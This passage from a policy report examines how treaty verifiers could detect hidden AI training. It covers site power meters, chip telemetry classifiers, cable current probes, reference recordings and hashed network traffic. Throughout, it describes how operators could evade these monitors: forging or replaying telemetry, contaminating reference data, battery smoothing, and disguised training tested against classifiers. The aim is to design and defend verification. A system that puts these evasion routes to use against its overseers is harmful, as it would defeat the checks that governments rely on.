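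Work other than training can also make power use rise and fall regularly. Besides the large inference batches mentioned earlier, servers that only read users' prompts may pulse much as training does when demand is steady, and so may a scientific program that repeats one calculation. An agreement might also permit fine-tuning, whose rhythm in the model (0.3 to 0.7 hertz) overlaps with that of training. The 0.40-hertz cycle at Dominion's site is also in the range of the A100's power-management rhythm, though that rhythm should fade in a large cluster because the chips' power controllers aren't synchronized.

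Gravitational-wave observatories deal with this problem by keeping a catalog of the repeating signals their own equipment produces. A verifier could compile one for each data center, but it would need access to the hardware. Without a catalog, an alarm shows only that something large at the site repeats about every second, and the operator still has to explain what it is.

### Why energy doesn't give the number of operations

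A rhythm is evidence of training but not of how much. For the amount, a verifier has to start from the relation between power and operations described earlier:

P = rF + P0,

where r is the energy per operation, F the number of operations per second and P0 the overhead.

Suppose a verifier has subtracted the overhead and finds that the chips drew 58 megawatts for calculations over 30 days, or 1.5 × 10^14 joules. At 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per operation, the site did 1.5 × 10^26 operations and broke a limit of 10^26, but at 2 picojoules it did 7.5 × 10^25 and complied. An error of 5 megawatts in the overhead would shift the estimate at 1 picojoule by 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

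A range that wide is realistic. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation on the same A100, doing the same kind of multiplication in the same 16-bit format. Most of the difference came from the values being multiplied. Across all formats, the range was 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation.

They then calculated how much extra work a meter could fail to exclude. They took for granted that the declared work really ran, which a power meter can't confirm by itself. The answer, β, is a multiple of the work the chip could do at full speed in its declared number format. It is the smaller of two limits:

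β = min[ h(r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔP0 ÷ (r_hidden × F_max), (1 − h) × γ ]

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, and F_max is the chip's top speed in the declared format. The first limit is the energy the verifier can't account for, divided by the energy each hidden operation uses. The unaccounted energy reflects uncertainty about the declared work (r_high − r_low) and about the overhead (ΔP0). The second limit is spare time, multiplied by γ because some number formats run faster than others.

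On the A100, a hidden operation could cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, the overhead was uncertain by 41.2 watts, F_max was 312 trillion operations a second and γ was 2. More declared work widens the energy gap but leaves less spare time, so the worst case comes where the two limits meet, at h = 0.42:

- Energy: 0.42 × 1.09 ÷ 0.51 + 41.2 ÷ (0.51 × 312) = 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16
- Time: 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

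A power meter might therefore miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity. This bound is pessimistic because it assumes every unknown takes its worst value at once. In tests on a second card, hidden work of up to 0.41 times capacity passed the check, so the true worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16 times capacity.

The verifier can tighten the bound if it knows more. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

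| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work it could miss |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 × capacity |
| What the declared work costs in energy, from running it again | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs as much energy as the real AI work the researchers tested | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and loaded throughout, so its overhead varied less | 0.059 |

For the second row, running the work again helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator ran it, because energy per operation changes with the chip's clock speed and voltage. No verifier can check that speed today, and without it the bound stays near 1. The third row is an assumption about the cheater, based on two layouts of one small piece of a language model.

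Even a bound of 0.059 leaves room for a lot of computation at a large site. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so 5.9% of a year's capacity at 100,000 chips is about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly twice the threshold used earlier. This is only an illustration, because the researchers measured single A100s with the chip's own energy counter and leave open how the bound applies to a whole site.

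The calculation uses only total energy, so a monthly electricity reading would work as well as two readings a second. More frequent readings might help a verifier who knew how fast real hardware can change its power draw, but nobody has worked out how much they would help.

### What a shared trace would give away

Two power readings a second at 16 bits each come to about 0.35 megabytes a day. Sending each government the traces from all 96 sites on Epoch AI's list would take about 33 megabytes a day, roughly a thousandth of the seismic network's traffic. Cost would not prevent governments from receiving this data, though secrecy concerns might.

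A power trace would contain no model parameters or training data. Its peaks would reveal the size of the site, which satellite images already show approximately. Its average would reveal how busy the site is. Epoch AI puts the typical average at 60% to 80% of capacity, but a competitor who knew a company's figure for a particular week could infer how well that company's services were selling. Sudden drops would reveal outages. A steady rhythm would show when a training run began and ended, perhaps long before the company announced a new model, and the length of each training step would give clues about the model's design.

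The utility may already know most of this, and Dominion has a much more detailed record for at least one site. But unlike a rival government, a utility doesn't build AI models and is subject to the same courts as the operator.

Releasing the data late would protect the schedule, as the long delays in exchanging missile test data under New START did. But a training run on 100,000 chips can exceed 10^26 operations in a month, so a government that received the data a year later would learn of a violation only after the model was in use.

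Some of the information could stay private without affecting the search for a rhythm. The detector subtracts the average power and compares the strength of each frequency with the typical strength at that moment, so halving every reading would not change the comparison. A meter could therefore remove the average from each five-minute window, multiply the rest by a secret number that changes every time, and sign the result. Every state could then run its own search for training without the data revealing the site's size or how busy it was. States would still see the step length and the schedule. However, they could no longer use the total energy to set an upper limit on the number of operations, and they would have to trust that the meter had scaled the readings as claimed.

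### When the grid wants the rhythm gone

Grid operators have their own reasons to remove the signal that the verifier looks for. Generators on a large grid naturally swing against one another, and a load that pulses in time with them can make the swing worse. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that the frequency of these swings used to be about 0.5 to 0.8 hertz and is falling toward 0.1 to 0.3 hertz, where slower patterns in AI workloads are strongest. In its alert, NERC named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to force such oscillations.

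One remedy is to install batteries or other energy storage at the site. Suppose the chips alternate between 110 and 90 megawatts. If the storage supplies 10 megawatts in the high phase and takes in 10 in the low phase, the grid delivers a steady 100. A meter on the grid side would then record a flat line, and no later analysis could recover the rhythm. Apart from storage losses, total energy would hardly change, so the limit on hidden operations would stay about the same.

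Partial smoothing interferes less with detection. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, weakening the power swing by half in a band near the training rhythm lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Weakening it by 90% or more, at 1.0 to 1.2 hertz, cut the detection rate to between 45% and 63%.

The verifier could put its meter between the storage and the chips. It could also add a second meter on the storage itself, whose reading in the example would swing between plus and minus 10 megawatts in time with the training. Either works if the storage serves a whole building or a row of racks. An agreement could require operators to install storage at that level, which would keep the load on the grid steady while still letting the verifier measure the swings. But if the storage is inside the racks, the meters must be there too, close to the chips and among equipment that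 the operator owns and maintains.

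## Readings taken at each chip

A meter on a data center's electricity supply measures the combined power use of thousands of chips and their cooling equipment. To find out what one chip is doing, a verifier can use two kinds of readings. Every modern AI chip has counters that measure parts of its own activity, such as its temperature, and software on the same machine can read them. The verifier can also measure the current with a probe clamped on the cable that feeds the chip. The probe measures only current, but it takes readings much faster than the counters, which cover many quantities. The verifier can also own the probe, whereas the counter readings pass through the operator's software before anyone else sees them.

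### Nine counters and how the chip makes them

NVIDIA's chips release their telemetry through a software library called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of its counters:

- how busy the processor is, as a percentage;
- how busy the memory is, as a percentage;
- how much memory is in use;
- power draw;
- temperature;
- the processor's clock speed;
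- the memory's clock speed;
- data sent to the rest of the computer;
- data received from it.

Reading them does not measurably slow the chip, and none of them contains model parameters or users' text.

The chip's circuit board produces the power figure in several steps. Yang and colleagues took some cards apart and found small resistors in the path of the current, with a circuit that measures the voltage across them. On recent data center chips, the reported value changes only about ten times a second, however often software reads it. The "instant" reading averages only 25 milliseconds out of every 100, which causes the gap in coverage described earlier. This is the only kind of reading available on the A100, whereas the standard reading on the H100 is a one-second average.

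On several other chip models, the averaging period depended on the version of NVIDIA's driver, the software that runs the chip. Drivers from before March 2023 averaged over one second, the next version over a tenth of a second, and later versions over one second again. Two identical chips doing the same work could therefore produce different logs if only one had its driver updated. A government that receives the readings also needs to know the driver version.

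NVIDIA said its power figures were accurate to within 5 watts. The researchers found that the error grows with power draw and is usually within 5%, which would be up to 35 watts on an H100 drawing 700 watts. The error is steady for any one card, so an analyst can compare a chip's readings over time, but comparing readings from two chips is riskier.

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) explains that the processor's clock speed is sampled at a single moment, while some of the chip's other activity figures are averages. Two numbers on the same line of a log may therefore describe different stretches of time. During one long calculation on an H100, the clock moved between about 1,200 and 1,560 megahertz, although the effect of the mismatch becomes negligible over several minutes. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies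 mainly on the chip's running total of energy, because one-second power averages blur the short phases of inference. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) warns that slow updates and smoothing can also hide brief spikes in power on AMD's chips.

### Recognizing training from one reading a second

Rahman and Tajdari read the nine counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to NVIDIA's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their software cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 figures from each, including averages, spreads and repeating patterns. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, then classified each window as training or not.

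It was right 98.2% of the time across nearly all the runs, including 421 of disguised training. Accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows. This is much better than a site meter achieves at one reading a second, probably because a site meter picks up only the rhythm of the training steps. The counters also show memory use and data traffic, which differ between training and inference in ways that last for many seconds.

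The classifier also labeled 3.06% of the other work as training. If that rate applied to every 30-second window, a chip that never trained anything would produce about 88 false flags a day. A verifier would have to combine many windows before accusing anyone, as with a site meter.

Accuracy depended heavily on the variety of chips the classifier had learned from. A classifier that had learned from eight chip models recognized training on the ninth at least 99.4% of the time. One that had learned from a single consumer card was often wrong more than half the time on data center chips.

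The researchers tested ways of disguising training over five rounds, acting as both evader and detector. When the classifier had seen no examples of one kind of disguise, it still detected 95.2% of the training disguised that way on average, and at least 99.6% when the training was spread across several chips. In the hardest cases, where the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, the detection rate was between 43% and 87%.

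Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the verifier an advantage in the long run. Training on a text takes about three times as much energy as reading it, because training adds a backward pass. But the counters don't record how much text the chip processed, so an operator could attribute the extra energy to more users, and the verifier would need another record to check that.

If governments share one classifier, an evader could practice against it. When several governments receive the readings themselves, each can keep a private classifier alongside the shared one, and an evader would have to fool classifiers it has never seen.

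The experiments used at most eight chips, all in one machine, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. A large cluster might be easier to recognize because its chips exchange so much data, but nobody has published a test of this.

### Whether to believe the chip

These detection rates assume that the readings are genuine, but an operator who controls the machine can fake or replay them. Gargiulo and co-author Gabriel Kulp point out that a better classifier would not help, because it never receives readings of the hidden work.

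Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that the hardware would have to provide:

- the monitoring program reads the counters by a route that the operator's software cannot alter;
- the hardware signs the readings, together with a fresh number from the verifier, so that old readings fail the check;
- the machine proves at start-up that it is running the agreed monitoring program.

If governments analyze the readings themselves, the choice of classifier on the machine matters less. They still need to know that the program passed on every reading.

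Current chips fall well short of this. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. The H100 has no sealed log. Its "confidential computing" mode is meant to protect data from the machine's owner, but NVIDIA says it does not cover advanced physical attacks, and other researchers have broken it cheaply.

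An outside power meter can catch crudely forged chip readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared a chip's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall for 49 runs on a desktop computer. During ordinary work, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt the chip reported. This comparison would reveal invented readings that implied the wrong power, but not replayed readings from work with similar power needs. Some disguised training also made the rest of the computer use much more electricity, which only the plug recorded.

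The chip maker would normally build the circuit that signs readings inside the chip, so every government would have to trust that company as an intermediary. NVIDIA already has a commercial interest in telemetry. In December 2025 it announced an optional service that lets data center owners track their chips' power use, temperature, workload and location, and said the software could only read data, not control the chips.

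Governments may not accept a foreign company in that role. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, contained a back door. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors. A treaty that relied on NVIDIA's signatures would face the same suspicion, and the US government would probably be just as reluctant to rely on Huawei's.

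### Asking the chip to do something instead

Monfared and colleagues look for evidence that a verifier could trust even if both the computer and the chip gave false reports. The verifier sends the chip a task containing fresh random numbers and times the reply. A correct answer shows that somebody did the work, and a slow one suggests that the chip was busy with something else. Three of their tasks load different parts of the chip: a search by trial and error, a long chain of calculations that extra processors can't shorten, and the multiplication of large matrices, which makes up most of the computation in AI models.

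The fourth task tests the chip's memory. The operator stores a large block of random data on the chip, 60 gigabytes in the tests on an H100. At unpredictable moments the verifier asks for a hash that the chip can calculate only by reading the block in a scattered order. If the operator has moved the block to the computer's ordinary memory to make room for an AI model, reading it takes longer. The extra delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to measure even over a network. A language model with 72 billion parameters did not fit beside the block, and the verifier could detect the model from the late replies.

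The first three tasks keep the chip working all the time, which uses power and slows legitimate work. The fourth, the memory test, needs little power but fills about three-quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100, so it suits chips that should be idle or running only small models. Monfared and colleagues have not set thresholds or measured how often the tests would miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

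Governments could share the results fairly easily. Anyone could recalculate the correct answers, although they would have to trust the verifier's clock for the delays. But a delay shows only that a chip was busy or its memory was full, not whether the chip was training a model.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe with a loop that clips around a cable and senses the magnetic field of the changing current. They recorded 930 ordinary five-second traces from one H200. For each language model, they recorded inference and three kinds of training, ten times each. The language models had between 4 and 21 billion parameters.

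The software reduced each trace to 30 figures, none of which depends on the overall strength of the current. It was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class.

The researchers then reduced the data in steps from the original ten million readings a second. Accuracy was 92.1% at 76,000 readings a second and 94.6% at 38,000, a 256-fold reduction from the original. Fewer readings should not give a better result, so differences of two or three percentage points are probably due to chance. But the classifier worked well without most of the original data.

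The table shows what this would mean for a treaty that sent chip readings to governments, assuming 16 bits for each number.

| What each government receives | One chip, per day | 100,000 chips, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Current at about 10 million readings a second | 1.7 terabytes | 170 petabytes |
| Current at 38,000 readings a second | 6.6 gigabytes | 660 terabytes |
| The nine NVIDIA counters, once a second | 1.6 megabytes | 160 gigabytes |
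| The 30 figures for every five seconds | 1 megabyte | 100 gigabytes |

Even after thinning, the current data would be more than 20,000 times the seismic network's daily traffic. The 30 figures would be only about three times that traffic, so governments would be tempted to exchange just the figures and delete the rest.

The researchers' own work shows the danger of doing so. They recorded another 680 traces of training disguised in four ways, and tested a classifier on each disguise using only examples of the other three to train it. It caught at least 99% of the training in every disguise but one, where it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model. The researchers then went back to the traces and added a test for a brief event that had barely affected the 30 figures. This raised detection of that disguise to at least 98%. A government that had kept only the 30 figures could not have run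 the new test on old data.

The thinned data may not have been enough either. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the effect of thinning only on ordinary traces, not on disguised ones. Their added test also distinguishes training from a briefly idle chip, partly by looking for high-frequency noise, including a tone at about 500,000 cycles a second. At 38,000 readings a second, the record no longer contains that tone. Governments could exchange coarse data every day, but only if the full traces stay under seal at the site for as long as a dispute might arise.

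Gargiulo and Kulp published their recordings and classifiers, and within three months Kimpson had tested two of the classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The one trained only on ordinary work mislabeled 2.4% of the recordings in which a model was processing users' prompts, but it completely missed one run of hidden training. The other, which was also trained on examples of disguised training, detected that run but labeled every recording of prompt processing as training.

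Kimpson used different equipment and workloads, so the result doesn't contradict the original 97%, but it does show that a verifier can't assume that an accuracy figure from one set-up will hold in another. It is also a small example of independent analysis. Kimpson found a weakness that the original accuracy figure had not revealed, and could do so only because the first team had released its data and classifiers.

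### Checking work against a list

Kimpson's own monitor learns what the operator's declared work looks like and flags everything else, rather than recognizing training directly. In the experiment, the declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. The 23.4 hours of recordings came from one H200 running a very small language model of 168 million parameters.

The monitor scores each five-second window by how much it differs from the declared work, and raises an alarm when three of five successive windows score above a threshold. Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside ordinary inference. The monitor detected all 188, typically three seconds after the first training step, although it had been given no examples of training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for most of that time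 and generated answers for only 28 minutes. The data are therefore compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour during inference.

An alarm from this monitor means that a workload is not on the list. Undeclared scientific programs set it off, and so do training runs that discard everything they learn. The operator may have an innocent explanation, so the alarm is a reason to investigate.

The monitor depends on two sets of reference recordings. It learns what permitted work looks like from the first set, and its threshold is the score that 5% of windows in the second set exceed. With good recordings, the threshold was 0.629, and even the hidden training most similar to permitted work never scored below 0.658. Kimpson then damaged the reference recordings in several ways.

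| What the reference contained | Hidden training | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| All declared work in the first set, answers and idle time in the second | All 188 episodes detected | One false alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Only answer generation, in both sets | The alarm was usually on before the training began | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Answer generation in the first set, answers and idle time in the second | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
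| All declared work, but with training making up 5% of the second set | The hardest hidden run missed | Fewer windows flagged than before |

The failure in the second row is obvious, but the one in the third is invisible, even though nobody has cheated. An incomplete reference can cause a failure that is as hard to notice as one caused by a corrupt reference. Here the reference includes no idle time, so the monitor gives idle windows high scores. Those windows also help set the threshold, and they raise it to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training.

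The case in the fourth row requires very little contamination. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, 90 seconds in all, to 340 windows of permitted work, which raised the threshold into the range of training scores.

A verifier can test a monitor that raises few or no alarms by running some known training on the chip. A working monitor flagged all of this training, and the one in the third row flagged 0.17%. But the contaminated monitor in the fourth row still caught more than 99% of ordinary training while missing the hidden run, so the test work has to resemble what a cheater would do.

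References can go out of date even when the operator changes nothing. One that Kimpson built from a few minutes of a single day flagged 29% of the same kind of work recorded on other days, so a usable reference has to cover several sessions.

### A shared trace needs a shared reference

If every government received signed current readings from a chip, along with the agreed threshold, they would all be misled in the same way in the third and fourth rows of the table. Each would find valid signatures, no gaps and no alarms, and would wrongly conclude that the operator had complied. Seismologists have less of this problem because they can compare a new signal with past events that many countries' stations recorded.

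To reach its own conclusion, a government therefore needs the reference recordings as well as the trace. It could then divide the recordings differently, choose its own threshold, or leave out a day it considers suspicious. With the recordings in the third row, it could work out that the first set lacked idle time, and fix the monitor if it had a recording of idle time to add.

The case in the fourth row would be harder to detect from the recordings alone, because a signature shows which probe made a recording and when, but not what the chip was doing. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings under conditions in which the operator cannot train. To trust the result, rival governments would each want their own inspector present, or at least a report from one they trust. The witnesses would also have to confirm which software was running, which would require access to things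 the operator may regard as secret.

Baker and colleagues suggest recording permitted work on the verifier's own chips instead. Nobody could then hide training in the reference, but its patterns would have to closely match those of the operator's chips. Kimpson's experiments used only one chip, so they don't show whether patterns from different chips would match that closely. The experiments also don't show how large a reference would become for a company that serves dozens of models under constantly changing demand.

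### What the readings can give away

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine counters privacy-preserving because nobody reads the model or its data. But analysts can still infer details about the model from such counters. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) read a chip's power and temperature about seven times a second while it ran published language and image models. From these readings, their software identified the model's family with more than 89% accuracy on average and worked out design details such as the number of layers. The models were small and already known to the software, so an unpublished frontier model would be harder to identify. NVIDIA, told of the findings, replied that customers with sensitive work should turn telemetry off, which an operator could quote to an inspector.

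Power readings can also carry information about users. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, studied models that keep a compressed memory of a conversation. Their software estimated the ages of 60 invented users from a chip's overall power, read every 20 milliseconds, without access to the users' text or the model's replies. Its average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for guessing the typical age every time. The method needed careful calibration and more than five minutes of repeated requests for each user, which an outsider with a passive log wouldn't have.

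Chip readings may expose the text itself in mixture-of-experts models, which send each fragment of text to a few of many specialized subnetworks. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) recovered 91.2% of the fragments in short passages using only the complete list of subnetworks chosen. They think power or electromagnetic readings might reveal such a list but did not test this. Coarser data may pose less risk. The software in *RouteScan* (2026) could not reconstruct prompts from combined chip telemetry, and its most confident guesses about cancer-related conditions were right only about half the time.

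Recovering a model's parameters takes much finer measurements. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered those of a small image-recognition network by holding an electromagnetic probe against a small chip and taking 20 billion readings a second. They also picked up signals through glass, from a meter away, while a larger card ran a language model, but they describe that part as exploratory.

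Thinning the current data from ten million readings a second to 38,000 would therefore protect some secrets better than others. The thinned data would be unlikely to expose a frontier model's parameters, because *Kraken* used about half a million times as many readings a second. But governments could not hide a model's general design this way, since seven readings a second were enough to identify a model's family.

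Shared references make the problem worse. A reference is a set of labeled examples from the operator's own chips, and the software from Chaudhuri and colleagues and from Fu and colleagues first had to learn from labeled examples. Labels such as "generating answers" would reveal less than a model's name or a sample of its users' prompts, but vague labels also make a reference harder for other governments to check.

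### An open archive of labeled readings

Data collection can begin before there is a treaty or tamper-proof chips. One current proposal is for publicly funded computing centers to publish their chips' telemetry, labeled with the work each chip was doing. Researchers everywhere could use it to develop classifiers, look for ways to fool them and compare different chips. Probes, network recordings and other measurements could follow. Switzerland would be a natural starting point, because its Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 NVIDIA chips and Swiss researchers have used it to train Apertus, a language model. Apertus's parameters and training data are already public, so readings that revealed its design would not harm its makers.

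The proposal was inspired by satellite navigation. In July 2019 Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week, and its operators explained little. Within roughly two months, volunteers had built a network of receivers, called Galmon, which has published data on the satellites' condition ever since. They could do this because the satellites broadcast to everyone and the European Union publishes the signal's format. But chip telemetry stays inside the building unless the operator releases it, and the operator might have a reason to forge it, which Galileo's operators did not have with their signal.

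One objection to a voluntary archive is that it would cover only the operators nobody suspects. An AI company could also contribute a few harmless readings and present them as proof of openness, while governments put off a real inspection system. Supporters accept that the archive would not verify compliance, but they want it to establish methods and common standards before negotiators need them.

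Recent experiments support that more modest aim. The three main studies used single chips or machines with at most eight chips, and nobody outside the companies has a set of labeled readings from a training run on thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari's results also suggest that collecting readings from many chip models would help classifiers work on new hardware. An archive would also help evaders practice, but a classifier that fails once people can study it could not have supported an accusation anyway.

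Kimpson's results limit how inspectors could use the archive under a later agreement. If a reference from one day fits the next day's work poorly, recordings from a Swiss supercomputer are unlikely to show what permitted work looks like at a company's site in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Inspectors would still have to make reference recordings on the company's own chips, with its cooperation.

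## Network traffic and digital fingerprints

The data on a chip's network cables show what it is working on, while power and temperature readings show how hard it is working. The network data include users' questions, the model's answers, training data and sometimes the model itself. A device called a network tap can copy this traffic without interrupting it. A full copy would support more independent analysis than any other record, but operators would have the strongest reasons to refuse it. The leading proposals therefore give the verifier only hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the traffic.

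### What travels over the cables

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya distinguishes the traffic that enters and leaves a data center from the traffic between machines inside it. The outside links carry users' prompts, the model's answers and the commands that staff use to run the site. Inside, a storage network carries training data, model parameters and checkpoints (saved copies of a model), while a compute network carries the numbers that chips exchange as they work.

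The data the chips exchange depends on how engineers divide the work. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the main methods, and large training runs combine several of them.

| How the chips divide the work | What they send one another | What determines the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip holds the whole model and takes a share of the examples | Gradients, once per training step | The number of parameters |
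| Each group of chips holds some of the model's layers | Activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer | The amount of text and the model's width |
| Several chips share each layer | Partial results, several times per layer | The amount of text, the width and the number of layers |
| Each chip holds some of the specialized subnetworks in a mixture-of-experts model | Activations for each piece of text, sent to the chips with the right subnetworks | The text itself, which determines the subnetworks |

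A copy of the storage traffic would contain the model's parameters, because they cross the storage network whenever a site loads the model. They also cross the outside links if the operator trains a model at one site and serves it at another. Encryption protects users' messages on the public internet, but companies usually decrypt them before they reach the chips, so a tap beyond that point records readable text.

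The volume is a problem too. A common type of link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second. At full load, its traffic over a day comes to

100 × 10^9 ÷ 8 × 86,400 = 1.08 × 10^15 bytes,

or about 1 petabyte, some 36,000 times what the whole seismic network transmits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that 100,000 chips answering users would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, or 3.5 petabytes a day. Most of that is packaging. In a common format for streaming answers, the word "Hello" travels inside a message of 228 characters.

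Traffic inside the site is far heavier. Cankaya calculates that the links joining one unit of 256 chips to the others could carry 204.8 terabits a second, as much as 2,000 of those outside links. Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap on internal traffic would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less.

### How a hash binds an operator

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, a widely used one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to calculate a file from its hash.

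Suppose an operator sends the verifier a hash of its record for 1 March. The record lists 8,000 chips training a permitted model. In September the verifier asks for the record itself. If the operator has changed 8,000 to 6,000, the file will no longer produce the same hash, so the verifier can detect the change without having seen the original. But the record may have been false from the start, which is why the verifier would want a network tap to hash the actual traffic.

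A hash hides a file poorly when the file has few possible contents. If a record can name only ten models, anyone can hash all ten names and see which one matches. Short pieces of a model's answers have the same weakness. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* calculates that one specialized chip could guess any meaningful passage shorter than about seven tokens in a month. It recommends putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

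Sending the hashes to every government would increase the number of possible attackers and give them decades to guess the hashed passages. But extra computing power doesn't help them much, because a thousand such chips could guess passages only about one token longer.

### A gateway on every outside link

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, also led by Cankaya, proposes a gateway on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The gateway overwrites each message's technical details that could hide a signal, sends the messages on at regular times and hashes their contents. The verifier receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the records.

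The verifier can later choose some of the hashes, and the operator must then send the matching records to a protected facility. The facility checks that the records produce the same hashes, re-runs the declared work to see whether it gives the recorded answers, and reports the result without showing the verifier the records.

To answer a challenge, the operator needs an index of what each hash covers. Suppose the gateway makes one hash for every 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If one answer is 120 tokens long and the next is 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. When the verifier picks that hash, the operator has to produce both answers and their prompts. Hashing every packet would create a huge number of hashes, while a single hash for a whole month would force the facility to repeat a month's work.

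The gateway is meant to keep an operator from taking the results of a forbidden workload out of the cluster unrecorded. Any traffic that carried them would leave hashes the operator might have to explain. The gateway can't stop the operator from running the workload inside the cluster, but the re-run records show how much of the chips' time went to declared work, and therefore how much was left for anything else.

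### Checking the hashes without a shared chip

The gateway design uses passive splitters, small optical parts that send some of the light in a fiber down a second fiber. A splitter contains no processor or software, so both sides can inspect it fairly easily. The design therefore avoids the need for a measuring box that both sides trust, which warhead inspections require.

The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes. The operator may suspect that this processor also sends out secrets, so a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the processor transmits. The operator has the original traffic, so it can calculate the hashes itself and check that the processor sent nothing else.

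The processor could still signal through the exact timing of its messages. To prevent this, the hashes pass through an operator-owned device that sends them on at regular times. The verifier may suspect that device of changing the hashes, so another splitter lets the verifier compare the device's input with its output. Each side relies only on its own electronics and on optical parts that both have inspected.

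This assurance is strongest for the two parties with equipment at the site. Another government could ask both for their lists of hashes, and a difference between the lists would show that one side had altered its copy. But that government couldn't detect an alteration the two had agreed on, and it would have to trust their word that every cable had a gateway. Collusion is unlikely if the United States and China are checking each other, though a third country that distrusts both would have more reason to worry about it.

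### What 3,200 challenges can find

The facility doesn't have to open every record. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier challenges k of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1% of the records are false, each challenge has a 99.9% chance of picking a true one. After 3,200 challenges, the chance of having found at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^3,200, or about 96%. The total number of records makes almost no difference, so a large site needs no more challenges than a small one.

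| Share of records that are false | 1,000 challenges | 3,200 challenges | 10,000 challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 96% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 27% | 63% |

These figures assume that the operator can't predict the challenges and that the facility recognizes every false record it opens. A faulty disk may also cause a mismatch, so the parties would need a way to investigate mismatches before making an accusation.

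Whether 0.1% is small enough depends on the agreement. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If every record represented the same amount of work, 0.1% would be 1.3 × 10^24 operations, which is far below a threshold of 10^26 but above the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

Random challenges, like random samples of racks, can easily miss something small. A site of this size would send out about 1,260 petabytes a year, and a one-terabyte model is less than a millionth of that. If the operator exported one forbidden model under a false description, 3,200 random challenges spread over the year would have about a 1 in 400 chance of selecting any part of it. The verifier would therefore also need evidence of how much the chips computed, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* recommends checking this in addition to using the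 gateway.

### Evidence that nobody can read yet

Every government could hold the hashes. With one hash per token, the most wasteful arrangement, the site would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year. One hash for every 100 packets would reduce this to 2 petabytes. A hash tree, a standard method that combines hashes in pairs until one is left, would shrink each day's list to 32 bytes. The operator could then prove that a particular record belonged to that day by supplying only about 44 other hashes, or 1.4 kilobytes.

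A government could use these hashes to authenticate raw data that someone else holds, by confirming that a record opened years later was the one the gateway had processed. But it couldn't use them to look for training, estimate the number of operations or challenge the verifier's conclusion, so the hashes are not themselves raw data.

Trust is therefore needed later, when someone opens the records. Governments still have to agree on who chooses the challenges, who runs the facility and whose software is used to check the contents. Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted computing infrastructure needed for re-running work "a tall order". The hashes stop the operator from rewriting its records while governments argue about access. If the operator keeps the records, analysts could also reexamine them later with better methods.

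### Storage, replay and other ways out

Storing a year of outgoing traffic would take about 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. They would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the site's cost. This estimate is pessimistic, and compression and more efficient packaging could reduce it greatly.

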